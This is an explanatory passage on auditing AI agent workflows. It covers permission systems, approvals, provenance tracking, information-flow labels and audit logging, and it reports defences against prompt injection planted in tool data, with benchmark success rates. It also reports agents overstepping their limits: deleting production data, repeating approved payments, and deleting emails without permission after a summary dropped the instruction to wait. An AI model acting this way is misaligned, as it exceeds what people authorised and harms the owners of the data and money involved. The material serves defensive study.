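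Researchers disagree about where the rules for such a check should come from. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no model output may shape them, even indirectly, because text that misleads the model into a bad call could also mislead it into a bad rule. That is feasible for a support agent with a short list of known tasks, but harder for a general assistant. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimum that a request requires, and they concede that this minimum is often unknown in advance.

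*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model draft the rules and limits what it can change afterwards. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "read orders, if the customer is A". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes updates as results come in. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect at once unless they allow an additional call, in which case an approver has to agree first.

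Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 1.0% against one that used Progent. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. These results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

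*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct policies, which people often get wrong, and because a malicious tool result might cause an update that relaxes the rules. The solver largely prevents the second problem, provided the approver refuses bad expansions. The first problem remains because, if the initial rules are too broad, every call they allow will pass and no one will be asked to approve it.

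SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built, checks how the workflow arrived at a call. Developers label each agent, tool and database with attributes such as its sensitivity and whether its content has been vetted. SEAgent blocks a call to a sensitive tool if the path to it began at an unvetted source. In the smart-home case, it would detect that the request to open the door came from the unvetted browsing agent. No attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The only evidence that it defends against the confused deputy is the smart-home case, since Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for that attack.

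SEAgent wrongly blocked 5.13% of the legitimate tasks that needed three or more tools and none of those that needed one or two. The 5.13% was only two tasks, and in both the agent read Wikipedia before doing something sensitive. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would again allow attacks that the rule was meant to prevent. They also assume that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to. Nobody attacked PocketOS. The deletion there began with a fault in the company's own staging environment, so a rule about unvetted sources might not have stopped it.

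Sharma and Grossman's AC4A attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. A user might grant read access to June 2026 in a calendar. AC4A works out which resources a call needs and allows the call only if the user has granted access to all of them. The same permission applies when the agent uses a web browser, where AC4A covers the forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees them. The evidence so far is two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, with no attack benchmark or timings. Sharma and Grossman consider upkeep the main practical limitation, because someone has to map every call and page element to a resource and revise the mapping when the application changes.

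All of these systems depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested their own design with wrong descriptions. With accurate descriptions, none of 9,584 security test cases led to an unsafe action. When they gave a false read-only label to tools that can make changes, 9,302 of the cases did. An auditor should therefore test what a sample of tools actually do before relying on their labels.

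A check also covers only the actions that pass through it. Shi and colleagues note that the version of Progent that runs as a separate proxy can't control tools built into the agent. If the agent can run its own commands and find a stray credential, it can bypass the check, so the company still has to remove such credentials.

### A second party for sensitive actions

Even an agent restricted to customer A's order can refund too much on it. For actions like this, companies have long relied on a second person. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, which the military needed, and neglected the integrity of records, which matters more to most businesses. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the three parts of their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions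 and an audit trail. *Commercial Security* explains that their version of separation of duties was meant to stop anyone from committing fraud alone without detection. For instance, someone who could both enter new stock and check stock out might adjust both entries to hide a theft.

A well-formed transaction changes data only through a procedure that keeps the records consistent. For the support agent, that could be a tool that refunds a single order and rejects any amount above what the customer paid. A tool that can run any database command would not qualify.

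Applied to refunds, separation of duties gives four roles:

| Role | Who might hold it | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The support agent | Can it send money without approval? |
| Approve | An employee other than the operator | Can the agent create or alter an approval? |
| Execute | The payment service | Does it refuse a request whose details differ from the approved ones? |
| Record | A log outside the agent's control | Can anyone in the other roles edit it? |

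The same party may hold different roles on different occasions. A clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, as long as nobody approves a payment they prepared. A fixed list of job titles can't enforce this rule, so software has to enforce it for each payment.

Some companies have a second agent approve refunds. If both agents hold the same credential, the first agent can record the approval itself, and nobody can tell from the log which agent did it. The company should give the approving agent its own credential and set the payment service to require approval under that credential, so that neither agent can complete a refund alone.

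Even then, the two agents may make the same mistakes. Suppose that each misses 10% of bad refunds. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad refunds get past both. If they run on the same model and read the same misleading email, nearly all of the 10% may get past both. People can defeat separation of duties by colluding, and two copies of a model can produce the same result without any agreement between them. A reviewer that works from different evidence, such as the customer's payment history, is more likely to catch the error.

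### One approval, one action

An approval should authorise a particular action a fixed number of times, usually once. Agents can exceed that limit when they retry. Xu and colleagues describe a user who approves a $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the system issues a new single-use token, the money goes out twice even though each token is used only once.

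To measure how often agents repeat requests this way, the researchers ran agents built on three families of models through 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout. The situations were deliberately awkward, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But timeouts are common, and a system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request.

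The proposed remedy is to count uses for each approval instead of each token. A permanent record ties the approval to the exact action and the number of times it may happen. Before the action runs, the system marks one use as taken, so a second request can't reuse it. The system also sends the receiving service a fixed identifier for each use. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the system retries with the same identifier, and the service returns the earlier result without paying again. The bookkeeping took 0.92 milliseconds on average. The system can't guarantee a single payment if the receiving service ignores the identifier, so the service's handling of it is worth testing.

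The record of approvals has to stay outside the model's prompt, because harnesses shorten long conversations to save space and can remove an approval or its limits in the process. An auditor can look for past failures by matching payments to approvals. The control failed if two payments were made under one approval, or if a payment differs from the approved amount.

### Naming the agent and the person behind it

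These checks depend on identifying who is making the request. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Ten agents that share an account are a single principal, so the company can't withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the other nine, and an auditor can't tell their actions apart in the service's log.

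Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and its requests should also name the person it acts for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) distinguishes impersonation from delegation in RFC 8693, its 2020 standard for exchanging tokens. With impersonation, the token names only the user, so the service can't tell the agent from the user. A delegation token names both, and can also list earlier agents if the task passed from one to another. Services must ignore those earlier agents when they decide on access. The list helps an auditor reconstruct the chain, but the company's own rules have to ensure that permissions shrink along it.

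IETF contributors have proposed extensions to such standards for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents and asked for comments. China has a national system that links each agent to a verified legal person or organisation. According to Shah and Kathrotia, two public agencies each hold part of the link, so identifying an agent's owner requires a separate legal order to each.

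A verified identity shows which agent made a request and for whom, but not whether the idea for the request came from that person or from an email the agent had read. Finding that out requires tracing the data.

### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

One objection to requiring human approval is that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Many companies have already dropped the approval step. In a survey reported by Zorz, 70% of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

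Better rules can reduce the number of approval requests. In Progent's tests, only 6% of rule changes were expansions that needed approval. As a rough illustration, if a company runs 50 agent sessions a day, each with 60 tool calls and one rule change after each call, approving every call would mean 3,000 decisions a day, while approving only expansions would mean 180. That is still about one every three minutes over an eight-hour day, which may well be too many for one person to consider properly.

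Progent cut the attacks' success rate on AgentDojo to 1.0% with automatic approval of every expansion, and to zero with careful human review. This suggests that most of the reduction came from the rules rather than the approver's attention. But the human reviewers followed the habits of someone with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted transfers. The benchmark also measures planted instructions, so it can't show how often a tired approver would approve an agent's unintentional mistake.

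It seems sensible to require approval only for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, and to show the approver the exact operation, target and amount. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, intended to create an opportunity for human judgement. A request that reads "allow database operation?" doesn't create that opportunity, because it doesn't specify the operation or target. At PocketOS, a request that read "delete a volume that holds production data" might have created one.

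Some systems let users avoid deciding which permissions to grant. AC4A, for example, has a mode that writes and grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman themselves call this mode "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log. An auditor who finds such a mode switched on should count everything it could grant among the agent's effective permissions.

The other objection is that restrictions make agents less useful. Nandakumara says that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Nandakumara adds that they plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

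Protection can make an agent less useful, and the size of the loss varies greatly between designs. Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps each tool in a separate compartment. On tasks that needed two tools, an unprotected agent got 79% of its tool calls right, SEAgent 71% and IsolateGPT 37%. IsolateGPT also took about three times as long as the unprotected agent and wrongly flagged 18% of these tasks as attacks. In a second test, where SEAgent had to retrieve earlier parts of a conversation, its accuracy on two-tool tasks fell to 50%, against 74% for the unprotected agent, although it did slightly better than that agent on the other tasks. SEAgent's policy checks took only a few thousandths of a second.

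Some of the loss in an agent's usefulness comes from how the system refuses its calls. Xu and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks that included an attack and compared ways of responding to a blocked call. The agents safely completed 9 tasks with a bare refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they could use the reason for the refusal to make a new plan. A company that finds its agent useless after an access audit should check its error messages before it restores the old permissions.

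## Tracing where data came from and where it went

An access audit shows which records the support agent could reach, but not how customer B's address got into customer A's email. To trace that, an auditor needs a map of the routes data can take through the workflow and a record of the route the address took in this task.

### The data-flow map

The map shows the sources where data enters the workflow, the transformations that combine or rewrite it, the stores that keep it, and the destinations that receive it. The auditor also notes who can write to each one, because text from an outsider may later mislead the agent.

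| Part of the map | In the example | Who can write to it or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Operator's request | The operator |
| Source | Customer database | Staff, and the agent when it adds a note |
| Source | Courier's tracking replies | The courier company |
| Transformation | Drafting the email | The model, from whatever its prompt contains |
| Store | Transcript | The harness |
| Store | Agent's memory | The agent, during every customer's task |
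| Destination | Customer's mailbox | The agent, through the mail tool |
| Destination | Courier's system | The agent, through the tracking tool |

The courier appears twice because each tracking query sends it an order number. A destination is easy to overlook when the agent uses a tool only to look things up.

The harness also moves data, and Shah and Kathrotia list eight ways it does so: it adds tool results to the prompt, loads rule files and memories, shortens long histories, writes new memories, merges old ones, carries out actions, hands tasks to other agents, and restores an earlier state after a failure. Each transfer can lose or leak something. For instance, if a restore resets the database but not the agent's memory, a detail the company thought it had removed can turn up in a later task.

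The company can test the map by adding an invented customer with an unmistakable address. After the workflow has run a few tasks, staff search every store and every outgoing message for that address. If they find it somewhere the map doesn't show, the map is incomplete. The search can miss copies that a model has reworded, so finding no unexpected copies doesn't prove that the map is complete.

### Recording the route with PROV

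*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from W3C, the body that maintains the web's technical standards, defines terms for describing provenance. An entity is a thing, such as a file or an email. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that has some responsibility for what happened, so the operator and the courier company are agents in PROV's sense too.

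PROV links these with named relations. For customer A's email, the record might include the following links:

| Item | Relation | Linked item |
|---|---|---|
| Email to A | was generated by | Final model call |
| Final model call | used | Final prompt |
| Final prompt | was derived from | Query result, courier's reply, memory file |
| Query result | was generated by | Database query |
| Database query | was associated with | Support agent |
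| Support agent | acted on behalf of | Operator |

The auditor follows the links back from the email to three items that could have contained B's address and opens each one. If only the query result contains the address, the query needs to be fixed. The auditor can then follow the links forward from that result to every other email whose prompt included it, so the company knows which other customers to check.

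PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no specific types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for both and supplies open-source software that records prompts and model calls while a workflow runs. The paper demonstrates the software on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices. One bad choice could affect thousands of later layers, and the record lets a researcher trace a bad layer back to the prompt that led to it. The evaluation is preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

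Shah and Kathrotia measured how much it helps to record links between each item and its sources. They planted faults in 120 simulated runs and tried to identify the step where each fault began. They identified the right step in 98.3% of the runs with full records, but in only 48.3% without the links. They designed both the faults and the records, so real failures may well be harder to trace, but the size of the drop suggests that the links are worth the effort of recording them.

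The harness itself should record the source of each tool result when the tool returns it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a check relied on statements of origin inside the tools' output. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control uses similar records to prevent harmful flows. The harness gives each item two labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the item. The trust label, which researchers usually call integrity, shows whether an outsider could have written or altered it.

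When the workflow combines items, the result takes the stricter confidentiality and the lower trust. Only people who may read every input may read the result, and the result is trusted only if every input is. *APPA* (2026), a design for agents, expresses this in one line, where *R* is a set of permitted readers and *t* a level of trust:

(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic rules. The confidentiality rule lets information be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The trust rule permits an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it.

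Suppose that the database returned both customers' records. The labels would then be:

| Item | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's request | Staff, A | Trusted |
| A's order record | Staff, A | Trusted |
| B's order record | Staff, B | Trusted |
| Draft based on all three | Staff | Trusted |

Customer A may not read the draft, so the confidentiality rule blocks the email. A colleague could still receive it.

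The trust rule would have let the email through, because all three inputs are trusted. A company can choose to require only one of the two rules. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, describes a version that lets data go to unauthorised readers if no attacker could have influenced the decision, treating any disclosure without an attacker as intentional. Customer A's email was a mistake made without an attacker, so this company should always enforce the confidentiality rule.

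The confidentiality rule would also block the email if the operator had typed B's customer number, because B's record would still carry B's label. The rule might not block it if the courier returned details of the wrong parcel, because the harness had requested details of A's parcel and would probably label the reply as readable by A. If B's details came from the agent's memory, the outcome would depend on whether the memory kept its label.

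### FIDES and RTBAS

Simple labelling can quickly make an agent useless. The courier's reply is untrusted because another company wrote it. Once the agent reads it, everything the agent does next also counts as untrusted, so the trust rule blocks even a correct reply to A.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides such data from the model. It stores the courier's reply in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still have the mail tool insert the variable's contents into an email to A. The rule can then allow untrusted text in the body while requiring that the decision to send and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted data. If the task requires information from the hidden text, the model can query a second model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, which makes it hard for a planted instruction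 to reach the first model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding data was not enough by itself. Blocking every attack also depended on the researchers marking as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. A company can't be sure it has found every field an attacker might use.

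The rules reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Part of this loss came from GPT-4o, which often confused the variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's stronger o1 raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and newer models would probably do better. But many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule is meant to prevent. A better model can't complete those tasks unless somebody grants an exception.

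FIDES also tracks only data that moves directly. If the support agent queried the courier only about customers who had paid, the courier could work out who had paid without receiving any payment data. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by also labelling each step with the data that determined whether it runs. Costa and colleagues considered full protection of this kind too restrictive, because it would effectively stop an agent from writing anything public after reading something secret.

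Before each step, the screener in *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates which parts of the history the step needs. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, a measure of how strongly a model's output responds to each part of its input. RTBAS combines the labels of the selected parts and masks everything whose label is stricter than the combined one. If the resulting tool call would break a rule, it requires the user's confirmation. A screening mistake may hide something useful or cause a needless confirmation request, but it can't let masked data through.

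On AgentDojo, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its rules. Compared with an unprotected agent, it completed up to 3% fewer tasks under attack and 7–10% fewer without an attack. Without an attack, it completed only 22–33% of Slack tasks, mainly because they often involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. These tests had no user to approve calls, so RTBAS skipped every call it would have asked about. In practice, a user could recover some of the lost tasks by answering those questions. The screeners also roughly doubled the time and price of a banking task.

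The tracking missed one planted instruction because it was in text the user had written, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the guarantees are only as good as the labels and rules behind them.

### Where provenance gets lost

Even a correct label is useless if a later step drops it, which can happen when the harness replaces older messages in a long history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether users' instructions survive this. They inserted some, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", into histories of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments). On average, the shortened histories kept 17% of the instructions.

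Results varied widely around that average, which includes two methods that kept almost nothing, neither of which uses a language model to write a summary. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on even longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, so the problem was not limited to inserted instructions.

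In another experiment, an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting them. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the harness summarised the history. After the summary, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. An auditor who read only the agent's final prompt in those 28 sessions would not see that instruction, so the company needs to keep both the original history and the summary.

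These tests measured only whether instructions survive, but a summary that omits the user's conditions may well also omit source labels, such as a note that an address came from B's record. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the instructions separately and add them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. The harness could protect source labels in the same way, by storing them outside the text that the model rewrites.

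Agents also lose provenance when they condense past conversations into memories. If a third party reports that a user lives in Seattle, the agent may store "The user lives in Seattle" as if the user had said so, and later change the user's profile on that basis. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods of writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory implied more authority than its source had.

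When the source lacked authority, the problem occurred in 17.8% of cases on average. The agent stored nothing about the claim in 74% of all such cases, but about two thirds of the claims it did store lost the limits on their use. In the one combination without a failure, the agent had stored none of these claims.

Zhan and colleagues gave agents memories that lacked any sign of their source. With no way to tell authorised from unauthorised requests, the agents carried out the requested action in 49.4% of the cases where the source authorised it and 50.3% of the cases where it didn't. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced the unauthorised rate only to 40.5%. A separate authority label reduced it to 5.8%, or 2.7% if the text also mentioned the source. In an end-to-end test, a model predicted the labels and the system stored them with the memories. Unauthorised actions fell from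 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

When agents share a memory, the system must also control who may read each entry. An agent might store "most late parcels this month went to Elm Street" after analysing every customer's orders, and another employee's agent might then retrieve it. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes recording which database columns each result came from. The system then releases the result only to someone who could have produced it from those columns themselves. The check takes less than a microsecond, but the extra records increase storage four to eight times. The method also needs fairly complete provenance. Shah and Kathrotia report that blocking the measured leaks required recording 75–90% of the provenance links.

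### Over-labelling

Keeping every label creates the opposite problem, which researchers call label creep. A summary of 50 messages gets the trust level of the least trusted one, so a single untrusted message makes the whole summary untrusted. Every later step that uses the summary inherits the label, and the agent gradually loses the ability to act.

Zhan and colleagues tested an extreme form of labelling, in which each memory received the most restrictive label of any source in the same conversation. Unauthorised actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but authorised actions also fell to 5.1%. The labels had blocked nearly all actions, and an auditor who saw only the drop in unauthorised ones would have thought the labels were a success.

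A workflow can be designed to keep untrusted data from mixing with other data. FIDES does this with variables, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately. A workflow can also replace old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent reads the untrusted data and returns a labelled answer, which the main agent can pass on without reading. The sub-agent can also use tools, subject to the rules for the data it has read.

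In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems that differed in size, mix of agents and how the agents were connected. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but no design choice could fully prevent the loss. The researchers conclude that companies also need a way to relax labels.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two standard ways to do that. Declassification permits a specified release of confidential data, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The support company might endorse the delivery date in the courier's reply, provided it is a date, and leave the free-text notes untrusted. Each exception is a decision to accept a risk, so an auditor should ask who approved it and check that it covers no more than its purpose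 requires.

A third remedy is to drop labels from inputs the model didn't use. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call. In one test it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%, and none of 34 attack calls got past a trust rule like the one in FIDES. Unlike RTBAS's masking, this estimate is made after the model has read everything, so it can remove a label that was needed. That risk may be more acceptable for a delivery date than for a medical record.

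Companies may not notice when a system treats too much data as untrusted. Some systems distrust anything without a label, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns can silently block legitimate work. A sample of blocked calls is therefore worth reviewing, along with the calls that went through.

### Why lineage doesn't prove influence

Over-labelling occurs because the harness can record what was in the model's prompt but not which parts affected the output. An engineer can often follow a value through ordinary software line by line, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so the safe assumption is that every input could have influenced every output. The link between the final model call and its prompt in the PROV record means only that anything in the prompt could have influenced the output.

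Estimates of which data influenced a tool call are still rough. Zhong and colleagues labeled by hand which kinds of private data each tool call used, then compared those labels with RTBAS's. The better screener matched the hand labels exactly for 70% of the calls, while labeling every call as using all the private data in the history gave an exact match for 57%.

An auditor can strengthen the case by comparing the email with the model's inputs. If the email repeats B's full address exactly as it appears in the query result, and no other input contains the address, copying from that result is by far the most likely explanation. The case is weaker if the email says only that "another customer nearby had the same problem", since the model could have made that up. Rerunning the final step with and without B's record can also help, but it can only show that the record could have led to such a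 sentence.

Lineage is more conclusive when it rules something out. If complete records show that B's order history never entered any prompt in the task, directly or through a summary or memory, the agent can't have copied it from the database during that task. Masking gives the same assurance for a single step, because the model can't use text it didn't receive.

Tracing sometimes leaves two possible routes for a leak. If the query result and the memory file both contained B's address, the company may never be able to tell from the records which one the model copied. It doesn't need to find out before acting, because either route could leak the address again and both need repair.

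## Deciding what to record

An auditor can trace customer B's address only if the harness stored the right details at the time, so the company has to choose what to record before anything goes wrong. The best place to start is the rules an auditor will want to check.

### From a rule to its fields

Suppose an employee must approve every email before the mail tool sends it. To check that this happened for a given email, the auditor needs to know what the employee approved and when, which comes from the approval step, and what the tool sent and when, which comes from the sending step.

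Nian and colleagues prove a proposition about what happens when one detail is missing. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the steps that could supply them. The rule is decidable only if the records of those steps together contain every field:

*F* ⊆ recorded(*s*₁) ∪ recorded(*s*₂) ∪ …

If the harness records a field at none of these steps, the field isn't in the combined set, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but it matters a lot in practice because more logging of the same kind doesn't help. If the company stored the full text, recipient and time of a million emails but never recorded approvals, an auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had approved any of them.

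A missing approval entry shows that nobody approved the email only if the harness reliably records every approval. Nian and colleagues treat the general problem of interpreting missing entries as open and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run. For the mail tool, the company can make the approval field compulsory and allow "none" as a value.

The proposition is slightly too strict for some rules, because not every verdict depends on every required field. Suppose the rule also requires the approver to be someone other than the operator, which makes the approver's name a required field. An approval dated an hour after the email went out still breaks the rule, whoever gave it. An auditor can sometimes prove a violation from one failed condition but has to confirm every condition to prove compliance, so missing fields often do the most harm to a company that followed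 its own rules.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules that depended on earlier events, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most chains of attack steps, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Working backwards from four rules for the support agent gives the following fields:

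| Rule | Fields the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| An employee approves each email before the tool sends it | Message sent and time; message approved, approver and time |
| No email to one customer after a read of another's record in the same task | Task, order of steps, customer number on every row returned, recipient's customer number |
| No refund above what the customer paid | Order number, amount refunded, amount paid |
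| Every complaint gets a reply within two days | Time each complaint arrived; time of each reply and the complaint it answers |

Unlike the other rules, the last one can be broken by doing nothing. If the agent ignores a complaint, the harness has no tool call to record, so the company must also record the complaint's arrival. Such omissions may be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark for coding agents in which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions.

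### A record for general use

Rules written in advance won't cover every question that comes up after an incident. The company also needs a standard record that the harness writes for every relevant action. For customer A's email, it might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the run | 14:02:31, task 8841, step 7 |
| Component | Mail tool, called by the support agent |
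| Principal | The operator who set the task |
| Permission or approval used | The agent's mail credential; approval 553, valid for one use, now used |
| Tool and arguments | Send email; A's address; message text stored as item 17 |
| Inputs and their sources | Item 3 (operator's request), item 12 (database rows for A and B), item 15 (courier's reply) |
| Result | Accepted by the mail server, with the server's message number |
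| Model and configuration version | Exact model version, version of the standing instructions, version of the tool settings |

The inputs field is most likely to explain the leaks, since item 12 contains B's rows. The version field lets the auditor check whether the leaks began after a change. It needs to cover the harness as well as the model's name, because the harness also affects behaviour. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which the same model used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task in one coding harness as in another.

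A log can include every action and still be almost useless if it leaves out the details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues therefore measure fidelity as well as coverage. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for the actions that appear in the log. Suppose a task involves ten relevant actions and each needs eight fields. A log that includes all ten but records only the time and the tool's name has 100% coverage and 25% fidelity, and the auditor can't reconstruct any of the actions. A log with complete entries for only five actions has 50% coverage and 100% fidelity. The auditor can reconstruct those five but may not know that the other five happened.

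Measuring coverage requires a second source. If the mail server lists 200 messages from the agent's account and the harness logged 190 of them, its coverage of emails is at most 95%. It could be lower if the agent also sent messages through an account that nobody checked.

It also matters when entries are written. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design for agent audit trails that writes entries before and after each action and when an error occurs. If the harness crashes while sending an email, the log will have a "before" entry with no matching "after" entry, so the auditor knows to check the mail server for whether the email was sent. If the harness wrote entries only after successful actions, the log would have no record of the email, even though it may have been sent.

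### What existing logs capture and miss

Most companies already have several logs, and none of them usually contains the whole record. The table shows what to expect from each, although settings vary:

| Log | Usually captures | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's log | Time, model, amount of text processed, sometimes the requests and responses | Whether the harness carried out a requested tool call; who approved it |
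| Harness's transcript | Messages, tool calls, arguments, results and errors | Approvals given in another system; sources that a summary dropped; actions outside the harness |
| OpenTelemetry trace | Order and duration of steps, tool names, agent and model versions | Arguments and results, unless someone switches them on; approvals |
| Database or cloud log | Account, time and operation | The task's purpose; the person behind a shared account; often the data returned |

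OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It describes each step of a run as a "span" and links the spans into a trace, which many monitoring products can read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source, the model the harness requested, and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ. In the standard's example, a request for "gpt-4" gets a response from "gpt-4-0613".

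For tool calls, the default trace records much less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes a tool call's arguments and results optional and warns that they may contain sensitive information. It also advises against capturing prompts and outputs by default. With these settings, a trace of customer A's task would show that the agent called the database tool and then the mail tool, but not whose records the database returned. An auditor therefore couldn't tell whether the agent had broken the rule against emailing one customer after reading another's record.

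Switching on the optional fields would fix that rule but not the approval rule. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions have no field for whether a policy permitted a call, whether a person approved it, or who delegated the task. TinyFish, which sells web agents, argues that the conventions are written for developers looking for bugs. This seems fair, because an auditor needs to know who allowed the agent to run, in addition to what a developer needs to know, such as which version ran and where it failed.

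A company can add its own approval field to its traces, and Shah and Kathrotia designed their records so that existing tracing systems can carry them. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* notes that the conventions are still under development, so the official field names may change. Tracing systems can also keep only a sample of runs, which is enough to measure average speed but may omit the run an auditor needs to investigate a complaint.

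Database and cloud logs are independent of the harness, but by default they often record mainly administrative actions. A cloud log may record the deletion of a storage volume automatically but record reads of stored data only if the customer pays for that option. Such a log would help more with the PocketOS deletion than with customer A's email.

The auditor also has to match entries across these logs, and timestamps alone may not be enough if several agents share an account. The harness can help by sending the task's number with every request, if the receiving service stores it.

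### Eight points at which to write a record

The standard record above covers actions, but in the case of customer A's email, the fault might have occurred earlier, when the agent loaded a memory or the harness summarised a long history. Shah and Kathrotia therefore write a record at each of the eight points where the harness moves data. Many of these records use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, which lets an auditor check later whether two texts are identical.

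| Point | What the harness records | What the record can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result enters the prompt | Source, trust and confidentiality labels, hash, the call that produced it | Planted instructions |
| The harness loads rule files and memories | Hashes of the files, tool descriptions and memories; which rules have an enforcing control | A rule that nothing enforced |
| The harness shortens the history | Instructions and identifiers kept or dropped; pointer to the full text | A condition that disappeared |
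| The agent writes a memory | Source items, writer, authority of the source | An unverified claim stored as fact |
| The harness merges memories | Source items, authority, entries replaced | Outdated entries or lost limits on use |
| The agent acts | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval, number of uses, time | An action without authority |
| The agent delegates | Task, data and permissions passed on; result returned | A delegate with excessive permissions |
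| The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and model-server state; actions already completed | An incomplete restoration |

Ordinary code can make most of the comparisons in this table, such as matching identifiers before and after a summary or comparing two sets of permissions. Checking whether a reworded summary still contains the user's conditions requires a model, which can make mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing that model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can review its judgement.

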